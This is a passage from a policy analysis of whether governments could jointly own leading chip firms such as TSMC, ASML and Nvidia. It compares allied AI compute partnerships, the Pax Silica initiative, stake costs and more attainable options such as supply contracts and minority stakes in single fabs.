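The threat to withdraw gives more leverage to the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines the project could not replace, than to a country that has contributed only money. Belfield suggests that the allies might start a project without the United States, using Dutch machines and East Asian chips, but doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. Leaving would also be expensive because the clusters would be in the United States, and an ally that had helped pay for a million accelerators would have to leave them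 there.

Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and first place for legitimacy is hard to reconcile with a structure in which one government makes the decisions. The imbalance of power between members could also grow. If the partnership went well, chip companies might sell their best products to it first and eventually to nobody else, so a country that fell out with the United States would have nowhere to buy them.

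### A partnership of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that excludes the United States. Their memo is addressed to "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little money to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can adopt American or Chinese models and risk losing access to them, or go without them and fall behind. The memo argues that a group of these countries could avoid this choice by training models together.

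By the memo's count, computing power in October 2025 was equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. The EU plans five "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. The memo projects that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, but says its method has serious limitations. That figure already looks low compared with the $105 billion that Nvidia may have to cover for OpenAI's campus in Ohio.

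Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences to the models in proportion to their contributions. Abecassis and colleagues leave licensing decisions to the founders and do not specify voting shares. They want member governments to supervise the project while appointed managers run it, because long searches for consensus have slowed some earlier international projects. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open the hardest question of what happens when the managers make a choice that one of the main contributors opposes.

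Dependence on American chips is a bigger weakness. The memo says that computing power in practice means American GPUs, and that the plan assumes continued access to them. The partnership would protect its members if the United States cut off access to its models, but not if it cut off access to its chips. Accelerators already in Europe would keep working, so members would have some years to respond. The memo says reducing the dependence would take separate investment in chipmaking, which it does not plan.

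Such an investment would extend the proposal, and it could suit some of the countries involved. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, the group would include ASML, two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, Samsung's foundry and Rapidus. A publicly funded computing project could be the large, patient customer that Rapidus lacks. The group would still need an accelerator design, American design software and American machines, so Washington could still block deliveries. But the group would have more to bargain with than one that owned only data centres.

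### Would the owners form a cartel?

Governments might use joint control to raise prices or favour their own companies. Lee (2024), a law professor at Seoul National University, makes this criticism of the proposed "Chip 4" alliance of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply*, and compares it to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates production. Lee writes that the four together accounted for 82% of the global chip market.

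Lee argues that the four governments could turn the companies into a "multinational SOE", a state-owned enterprise under several governments, without buying any shares. This would happen if the governments decided together what each company made, where it built plants and who could buy the chips. Lee expects such companies to become less efficient and less innovative. The companies could also break competition law in places outside the alliance, such as the EU and China, by discussing their business plans with competitors.

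As evidence, Lee cites the fabs that TSMC built in Arizona and Kumamoto and the one Samsung built in Texas, despite higher costs and less local expertise. These decisions show that governments can influence chipmakers, but they aren't evidence of governments acting together, since the United States and Japan each offered subsidies for plants on their own soil. TSMC has also kept control of its prices and remained very profitable.

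Joint owners would not all want higher prices. Suppose TSMC charged its customers $10 billion more for the same wafers. A government with 10% of the company would gain $1 billion. If companies in its country bought 5% of the wafers, they would pay $0.5 billion more, and the country as a whole would gain $0.5 billion. If they bought 70%, roughly North America's share of TSMC's revenue in 2024, they would pay $7 billion more, and the country would lose $6 billion. Leaving aside taxes and the costs that chip designers pass on to their customers, a country gains from a price rise when its share of the ownership is larger than its share of the purchases.

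American membership would therefore restrain a general price rise. It would do less to protect countries outside the group, because all the owners could gain by charging outsiders more. A rule that every customer pays the same price, like the one Intelsat had, would prevent that. The owners could still raise prices indirectly by building fewer fabs, which would be harder to detect because chipmakers often delay fabs for ordinary commercial reasons.

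### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led partnership, is the closest thing the industry has to a pool of allied capital. It began with a declaration on 12 December 2025. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended the launch as guests.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages joint work on everything from minerals to AI models, seeks to reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers, and states that its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". It creates no shares, votes or duty to supply chips, so a country that was refused an export licence for accelerators could not claim that the refusal breached the declaration.

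Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly. MeriTalk lists Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain as signing alongside the United States before Qatar joined on 12 January 2026. The United Arab Emirates signed soon afterwards, and India also joined. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands were among those that signed in June, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signing. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August.

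Ten of them went further on 15 November 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting sensitive technology and setting up five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC have their headquarters, did not sign.

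In March 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, announced a separate investment consortium to which the United States would contribute $250 million. Bloomberg Law's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) names Japan's SoftBank and the state investors Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi as other participants. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors* adds that the consortium is voluntary and will also include sovereign wealth funds from Qatar and Sweden.

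The widely quoted totals of $1 trillion and $4 trillion greatly overstate the consortium's size. The founding investors already manage roughly $1 trillion, most of it committed elsewhere, and the $4 trillion is a target. Even the American $250 million was only a plan in March. The State Department said it "intends, working with Congress" to provide the money from its foreign assistance budget, according to LatestLY's *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. The money would go to minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing that support chip supply chains. In June the department committed $50 million in foreign assistance, but it is unclear whether this was part of the $250 million.

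There seems to be no public record of the consortium buying a stake in a chip company, or in anything else, by early December 2026. Temasek owns shares in TSMC, but they are its own and not the consortium's. *Rubio* (2026), an article by the Indian news agency ANI, reports that in August Secretary of State Marco Rubio linked Pax Silica to a $3 billion investment in mining. That investment was an American programme for mines and training in the United States, not a purchase by the consortium. Pax Silica's more practical results so far include Pax Pass, a system to speed the movement of supply-chain goods between members, and a training programme with Stanford University.

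If the consortium did invest in a leading-edge fab, the American contribution would pay for less than 1% of a $30 billion module. The other investors would have to provide nearly all the money, and they normally look for a good return. They might get one from TSMC, but a new foundry could lose money for many years. Governments that wanted a second supplier would probably have to promise to cover some of the losses.

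Washington has a larger role in the consortium than its financial contribution would suggest, because it will administer the pool and controls the export licences that many members need. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, although the State Department has always described it as mainly about AI. The United States would be the strongest member of such a club without owning more of it than any other member. Because the consortium is voluntary, investors can refuse to fund projects they dislike, a protection that MacAskill's smaller shareholders would lack.

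## Whether governments and companies would agree

A jointly owned chip company would need the consent of far more parties than a voluntary fund like the Pax Silica consortium would. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could each stop it by law, because each can forbid a foreign purchase of a chip company on its territory. Countries that supply machines, memory or materials could also idle the new owners' plants by refusing export licences.

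### What each party would want

| Party | Would give up | Would gain | Main fear | How it could block a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Freedom to set export rules alone | Allies' money, a more secure supply | Foreign vetoes, leaks to China | Investment review, export licences |
| Taiwan | Sole say over where TSMC's newest processes go | More countries with an interest in its safety | Becoming dispensable | Approval of foreign investment, technology rules |
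| Netherlands and EU | Control of ASML's exports | Partners against American pressure | ASML losing its independence | Dutch investment review, EU merger control |
| South Korea | Public money, perhaps some control over memory | A firmer claim on accelerators | Paying for Samsung's main competitor | Review of takeovers involving core technology |
| Japan | Public money, some control over materials | Orders for Rapidus and Japanese suppliers | Damaging its alliance with Washington | Investment review, export licences |
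| China | Part of its drive for self-sufficiency | Leading-edge chips | Being cut off again | Merger review, rare-earth licences |

Every version of joint ownership needs American consent. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can forbid them. CFIUS could probably review foreign takeovers of TSMC and ASML as well as Nvidia, because TSMC has fabs in Arizona and ASML builds its light sources in San Diego.

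The American government seems to have less reason to agree. American companies already buy most of TSMC's output, and the government already decides which foreign customers may have the best chips. Joint owners would want to limit that power. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the American government used export controls in 2026 to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. American allies lost access too, and Leicht thinks officials had not seriously considered the effect on them. A government that acts this way is unlikely to accept a rule that it must ask eight partners first, though the episode also explains why the partners might want one.

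Taiwan could gain protection if more governments owned shares in TSMC, but it would worry that the new owners would ask the company to build its newest fabs elsewhere. A treaty like the one behind Urenco would also be difficult to sign, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and a chip treaty could use a similar formula, though Beijing would probably object.

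The Dutch government can review any purchase that gives a buyer significant influence, starting at 10% of the votes, over a company with highly sensitive technology. ASML's managers would be hard to persuade too. In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, objected to a much milder idea, a European Commission plan to help steer or monitor "strategic projects" that receive state aid. He wanted companies to propose the projects and warned of bureaucracy (Sterling, *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'*).

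South Korea and Japan have less to gain from owning part of TSMC. Korean taxpayers would be funding the main competitor of Korea's largest company, and Japan is already spending heavily on Rapidus. Leicht doubts that either country, or Britain, would reliably join a project that Washington opposed, because all three depend on American security guarantees. They might join one that Washington led.

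China's role would be the hardest to settle. Owning part of the shared supply chain would give China less reason to build its own, but the United States would have to abandon the main aim of its export controls, and Beijing would have to accept Taiwan as a partner. China can also obstruct a deal that excludes it. Its competition authority reviews foreign mergers between companies with large enough sales in China. Qualcomm dropped its purchase of NXP in 2018, and Intel dropped its purchase of Tower Semiconductor in 2023, because the authority had not approved them in time. The review covers changes of control, so it probably would not apply to a small shareholding.

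### The plan for Intel's fabs

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked TSMC to help rescue Intel's factories. This led to the closest thing so far to a plan for shared ownership of leading-edge fabs. Intel would separate its foundry division, TSMC would run it and own less than half, and American chip designers would own much of the rest. The owners would all be companies from two countries, with no government among them. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC and Intel foundry joint venture reportedly still in the works* relays a Reuters report, based on four unnamed sources, that TSMC approached Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm before 3 March.

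Intel, TSMC, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm declined to comment on the proposed joint venture, and Broadcom and the White House did not respond, Chen reports in *TSMC reportedly proposes joint venture for Intel's foundry division*. The administration had already shown reluctance to let a foreign company operate Intel's American fabs, so TSMC's share had to stay below half. Some Intel executives opposed splitting the company. They also maintained that Intel's 18A process was better than TSMC's 2 nm process, so they had little wish to replace it.

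The four designers had good reasons to refuse. Intel's plants and property had cost about $108 billion. If TSMC had taken 49% at that price and the designers had split the rest equally, each would have paid about $14 billion. Intel's foundry division lost $13.4 billion in 2024, and at that rate each designer's share of the losses would have been about $1.7 billion a year. The price would surely have been lower for a business losing that much, but the designers already had capacity reserved at TSMC and had long ago chosen not to own fabs.

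TSMC's reasons were technical as well as commercial. Intel's fabs use different machine settings and chemicals, so moving TSMC's processes into them would have been very difficult. If it had worked, TSMC would have created a competitor to its own plants and owned less than half of it.

In April 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company was not discussing a joint venture, technology licensing or technology transfer with any other company. No joint venture followed. The US government and Nvidia both preferred minority stakes in Intel to running it themselves. The government took its stake that August, and Nvidia agreed in September to buy $5 billion of Intel shares.

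### An American stake in TSMC

Bose and Cherney reported for Reuters in August 2025 that while the Commerce Department was negotiating for a stake in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also exploring stakes in TSMC, Samsung and Micron in return for CHIPS Act grants. The grants came to $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.75 billion for Samsung, and the government had not yet paid out much of the money. TSMC declined to comment, and the other two companies did not respond.

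Washington had little to bargain with because its grant to TSMC was small relative to the company's value. TSMC was worth about $1.2 trillion at the time, so $6.6 billion would have bought 0.55% of it. Today it would buy 0.36%. TSMC could also have paid for its Arizona fabs without the grant. Within days, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials did not plan to seek shares in companies that were increasing their American investment, and that TSMC's executives had discussed returning the money if asked for shares. The government did not take a stake in TSMC.

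In the Taipei Times, Lin Wen-pao, a Taiwanese professor of business management, argued against a US government stake in TSMC. Lin's argument was that TSMC's success depends on treating competing customers alike and keeping its technology to itself. A government shareholder might ask for more information than other investors get and use it to help a competitor such as Intel, or might press TSMC to favour some customers. The argument is stronger now that Washington owns part of Intel, because a stake in TSMC would make it a shareholder in both companies.

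As a compromise, Lin suggested that the government take shares only in TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, or take non-voting shares, which would pay dividends but give it no say in management. The same money would buy a much larger stake in the subsidiary than in TSMC as a whole. When TSMC was awarded its $6.6 billion grant, it planned to spend just over $65 billion on its first three Arizona fabs, so the grant would have covered about a tenth of the cost.

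The neutrality argument applies to joint ownership too, though perhaps less strongly. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each owned a tenth of TSMC, none could easily get its own companies served first, since the other two would notice and object. A customer such as Apple would still have to trust three governments, rather than one, to keep its plans secret.

TSMC is already less neutral than it was. In November 2026 its board approved buying up to $500 million of shares in each of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *TSMC Aktie* (2026). Both companies are large users of accelerators, and OpenAI is designing one of its own, so TSMC now has a small financial interest in which AI developers succeed. The holdings are tiny relative to the size of the companies, however, and neither company competes with TSMC's main customers the way Intel competes with AMD.

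### The "50-50" request

In September 2025 Lutnick asked for plants instead of shares, saying in an interview that Washington wanted half of the chips for the American market to come from American fabs and half from Taiwan. He argued that the United States could defend Taiwan more easily if it did not depend on the island for its supply. The administration could back up the request with its proposed 100% tariff on imported chips, which would exempt companies that built in the United States. It was also considering a rule that companies make one chip there for every chip they imported.

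Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, said that Taiwan and the United States had not discussed a 50-50 split and that Taiwan would not agree to one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan proposes strategic tech alliance with the White House*, Cheng offered what she called the "Taiwan Model". Taiwanese companies would decide for themselves where to invest, and Taiwan's government would support them with credit guarantees and investment insurance and share its experience of building science parks. The United States would provide land, visas and simpler regulations.

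Nobody had defined "half", which was part of the trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Washington's ambition for a 50/50 semiconductor deal with Taiwan* quotes the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who asked whether the target covered only advanced chips, whether it included packaging, and whether it counted chips used in America or chips bought by American companies. Kuo expected TSMC's American fabs to have 10–15% of its capacity by 2030 and 25–30% around 2032. North American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. If they also used 70% of its capacity, American fabs with 30% of the total would meet 43% of their needs (30 ÷ 70). So if Lutnick's target counted chips bought by American companies, TSMC was already on course to come close to it. But chips made in America reportedly cost customers about 30% more.

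The two governments reached a trade agreement in January 2026 that looked much more like Cheng's offer than Lutnick's. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and their government promised to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. Companies building American fabs could import a quota of chips without extra tariffs. TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July. In November the US trade representative proposed new tariffs on Taiwanese goods but apparently excluded chips, according to AktienCheck's *TSMC Aktie* (2026), which describes the Arizona plants as political protection for the company.

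In these talks, American pressure produced a great deal of investment but no control over TSMC. Washington also bargained alone each time, and there is no sign that it considered offering Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands a share of what it was asking for.

### What the shares would cost

The table uses the three companies' closing share prices on 4 December 2026. A one-third stake is a useful size to price because mergers and charter changes at a Taiwanese company normally need two-thirds of the votes cast, so a shareholder with slightly more than a third can block them.

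| Company | Market value | One-third | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $1.83 trillion | $610 billion | $915 billion |
| ASML | $520 billion | $173 billion | $260 billion |
| Nvidia | $3.36 trillion | $1.12 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| All three | $5.71 trillion | $1.90 trillion | $2.86 trillion |

TSMC closed at NT$2,260, according to 聯合新聞網's *指數一路南下！台股收低1,079點跌破41K 台積電下挫55元收盤*, and has about 25.9 billion shares. Its value is converted at NT$32 to the dollar. ASML closed at €1,235, according to *ASML-Aktie ist AEX Verlierer* (2026). *ASML Aktienanalyse* (2026) gives its latest quarterly profit as €4.96 billion, or €12.95 a share, which implies about 383 million shares and a company value of €473 billion. The dollar conversion assumes $1.10 to the euro. Nvidia closed at $138.81, according to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls*, and has about 24.2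 billion shares, based on the values in ПРАЙМ's *Nvidia опустилась на третье место в списке крупнейших компаний мира* (2026).

A third of TSMC would cost about $600 billion, which is 2,400 times the $250 million that Washington planned to put into the Pax Silica consortium. Even if the consortium's founding investors spent all of the roughly $1 trillion they manage, they would cover only about half the cost of a one-third stake in all three companies.

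The sums look more plausible beside spending on AI data centres. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion between them that year, mostly in data centres. A third of TSMC would cost roughly that much, and half of all three companies would cost a little over four times as much. Investment across the whole industry must be higher than the four companies' total, since Nvidia's revenue alone is running at about $460 billion a year. Money on this scale is available, but the companies spending it want computing power, and they get more of it by buying accelerators than by buying shares.

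Governments would probably have to pay more than the table shows, because buyers who want control usually offer 20–40% above the market price. At a 30% premium, half of TSMC would cost about $1.2 trillion. Under Dutch law, anyone who gains 30% of the votes in a listed company must normally offer to buy all the other shares, and investors acting together count as one. A group of governments that wanted a third of ASML might therefore have to be ready to pay for all of it.

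Unlike subsidies, however, shares would give the buyers a valuable asset. TSMC earned NT$763 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC Aktienanalyse* (2026). At that rate it makes about $95 billion a year, or 5% of its market value, and a third of that profit would be $32 billion. Governments could borrow the money at less than 5%, but TSMC spends most of its profit on new fabs, so the owners would receive little of it in cash.

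The buyers would also take a very large risk. Nvidia's shares fell 42% between 6 October and 4 December. A group that bought a third of the company at the start of that period would have paid $1.93 trillion and lost about $810 billion in two months. Hong (2026) notes in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that about a quarter of Nvidia's value on 23 November had been added after the news of its chief executive's return. Buyers cannot be sure of keeping the people who make the shares valuable, especially if those people dislike working for governments.

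TSMC's price has mostly risen. The company was worth $1.43 trillion at the end of March 2026, according to *TSMC doubles market cap, climbs to ninth in rankings* (Taipei Times, 2026), so the price of a third of it rose by about $130 billion in eight months. ASML was worth $674 billion in June, according to *ASML becomes Europe's most valuable company ever* (James, 2026), and its price has since fallen by almost a quarter. Negotiating a treaty could easily take four years, as Intelsat's did, and nobody could say at the start what the shares would cost at the end.

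### A stake in one new fab

Buying a third of TSMC would cost 68 times as much as buying 30% of a single fab. At $30 billion for a 2 nm-class module that starts 20,000 wafers a month, the fab stake would cost $9 billion, about what the US government paid for its Intel shares. Six governments sharing that cost equally would pay $1.5 billion each.

The fab stake could still provide a useful number of chips if the agreement gave the owners a matching share of the output. They would receive 72,000 wafers a year, enough for about a million GPUs at 29 good Rubin-sized dies per wafer, as in the earlier yield example. Leicht estimates that middle powers trying to build a leading AI model together would need about 3 million Blackwell-class chips over four years. The fab stake could supply that many in three years of full production, which would begin three to five years after construction started.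 The owners would also need a chip design and more than 8 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory a year.

TSMC has already accepted partners in Kumamoto and Dresden, but only for older processes. Its leading-edge fabs have more customers than they can serve, so governments would have to offer something TSMC lacks, such as a promise to cover its losses if demand fell before a new plant had paid for itself.

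Competitors can own a supplier together when it is small and all of them need it. In 2023 Intel agreed to sell TSMC about 10% of IMS Nanofabrication, which makes machines that draw the patterns on masks. The deal valued IMS at $4.3 billion, and Intel kept the majority. A single government can also buy a company of that size. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR, a leading maker of EUV photoresist, for about ¥900 billion (roughly $6 billion). Several governments could share ownership of a photoresist maker, or of a second supplier of some machine part, much more easily than they could share ownership of TSMC, and losing some of those products would hurt buyers nearly as much as losing TSMC's.

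### Contracts, plants at home and bargaining power

Governments have easier ways to get chips than buying shares. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea, with up to 50,000 for government projects and the rest for large Korean companies. The agreement required no treaty and gave no country a vote. A new American export rule could stop the deliveries, but it could also stop deliveries to a government that owned shares.

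A government has legal authority over a chip plant in its own country, but not over one that supplies it with imported chips under contract. A domestic plant costs much more than such a contract, takes years to build, and needs Taiwan's permission to use the newest processes. The EU aimed to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but is now expected to reach 11.7%, according to the European Commission's own research. The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission's public consultation for the Chips Act* cites estimates by ASML that reaching 20% would take more than €250 billion, which at current prices would buy more than half of ASML.

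The Centre, a European think tank, recommends "strategic indispensability" instead. A country is indispensable if only it can supply something others need, which gives them a reason to keep selling it what it needs. Europe would stop aiming for a fixed share of production and protect what others cannot replace, such as ASML, Zeiss's mirrors, Trumpf's lasers and the Belgian research centre imec. EU countries would decide on export controls together. They would also agree in advance on how to retaliate against a government that cut off their chips, and a fund would compensate European companies that lost business.

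This strategy has a large practical advantage over joint ownership because Europe could begin it without anyone else's consent. It also conflicts with joint ownership, because the Centre wants to prevent "foreign capture" of companies like ASML. The Netherlands could hardly threaten to withhold ASML's machines from the United States if Americans sat on a governing committee with a veto.

A European threat to withhold EUV machines and servicing may be weaker than it sounds. Most of the machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so Europe would have to hurt TSMC and Samsung to pressure Washington. Fabs could keep using the machines they already have, and yields would fall only gradually without ASML's servicing. A US ban on accelerator exports would affect Europe much sooner, by stopping its data centres from expanding. The United States could also retaliate by cutting off the supply of light sources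 from San Diego, and then ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone.

Leicht thinks chokepoints are of limited use under normal conditions but could protect a joint AI programme of middle powers. If Washington refused to sell accelerators to the programme, its members would withhold machines, materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. This would hurt Nvidia directly, and the company might lobby the American government to give way. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet that would use up most of the members' bargaining power. The most likely early members, the EU, Canada and Australia, do not include a maker of high-bandwidth memory, so the threat would depend mainly on withholding ASML's machines. Leicht puts the programme's cost at around $500 billion over four years and does not expect governments to pay it.

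Europe's indispensability works best as a deterrent that Europe never has to use. It gives other governments a reason to hesitate before banning exports, but Europe would still need a supply contract to have a right to any wafers. The two policies therefore complement each other.

### Which forms are attainable

The table ranks the main options from most to least attainable.

| Rank | Form | Who would have to agree | Reason for its place |
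|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply contracts | Seller, and sometimes a licensing government | Governments and companies already use them |
| 2 | Small shareholdings bought on the stock market | Sellers only, in most cases | Norway and Singapore already hold them in TSMC |
| 3 | Plants at home | Company, host country, Taiwan for the newest processes | Under way in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden |
| 4 | Joint European use of chokepoints | EU member states | Needs no outside consent, but members must share control of exports |
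| 5 | A joint minority stake in one new fab | TSMC or another chipmaker, host country, several governments | Affordable, but TSMC does not need the money |
| 6 | A blocking third of TSMC or ASML | The home government, the United States, perhaps China | Costs hundreds of billions and threatens customers' trust |
| 7 | Majority ownership of TSMC, ASML or Nvidia | As above, and more competition authorities | Costs up to $1.7 trillion, before any premium, for one company |
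| 8 | A treaty company that includes the United States and China | Nearly everyone | Conflicts with American export controls and China's claim to Taiwan |

The options that would do most to stop one country from coercing another rank near the bottom, because they would take power from the governments that would have to agree to them. Small shareholdings rank second only because they change almost nothing. A stake in a single fab is the most ambitious kind of joint ownership that looks possible within a few years. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus are probably more likely to agree to this than TSMC, since all three need customers and Rapidus also needs money.

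A slump in AI spending is most likely to change this ranking. When Intel was losing billions of dollars, it accepted the American government as a shareholder. TSMC is highly profitable and has more orders than it can fill, but it has committed to very large investments in Arizona. Investors are already nervous. TSMC's American-traded shares fell on 4 December after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, some 20% below OpenAI's target. If orders fell sharply while the fabs were under construction, TSMC might welcome governments that would pay for 30% of a plant, and the joint fab stake could move up to third place. But chips would then be plentiful, and governments might no longer see a reason to buy a stake.

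A sudden American ban on selling accelerators to allies would make Europe much more willing to use its chokepoints, and Japan and South Korea might reconsider their doubts about joining. It would not make a shared company with the United States any easier to negotiate.

The last three forms would become realistic only if Washington wanted something it could not get by pressure alone. The best candidate is an agreement with China to limit dangerous AI. China would have little reason to trust monitoring that rested on American export law, so shared control of some plants, with inspectors from both countries, might be worth accepting to secure the agreement.
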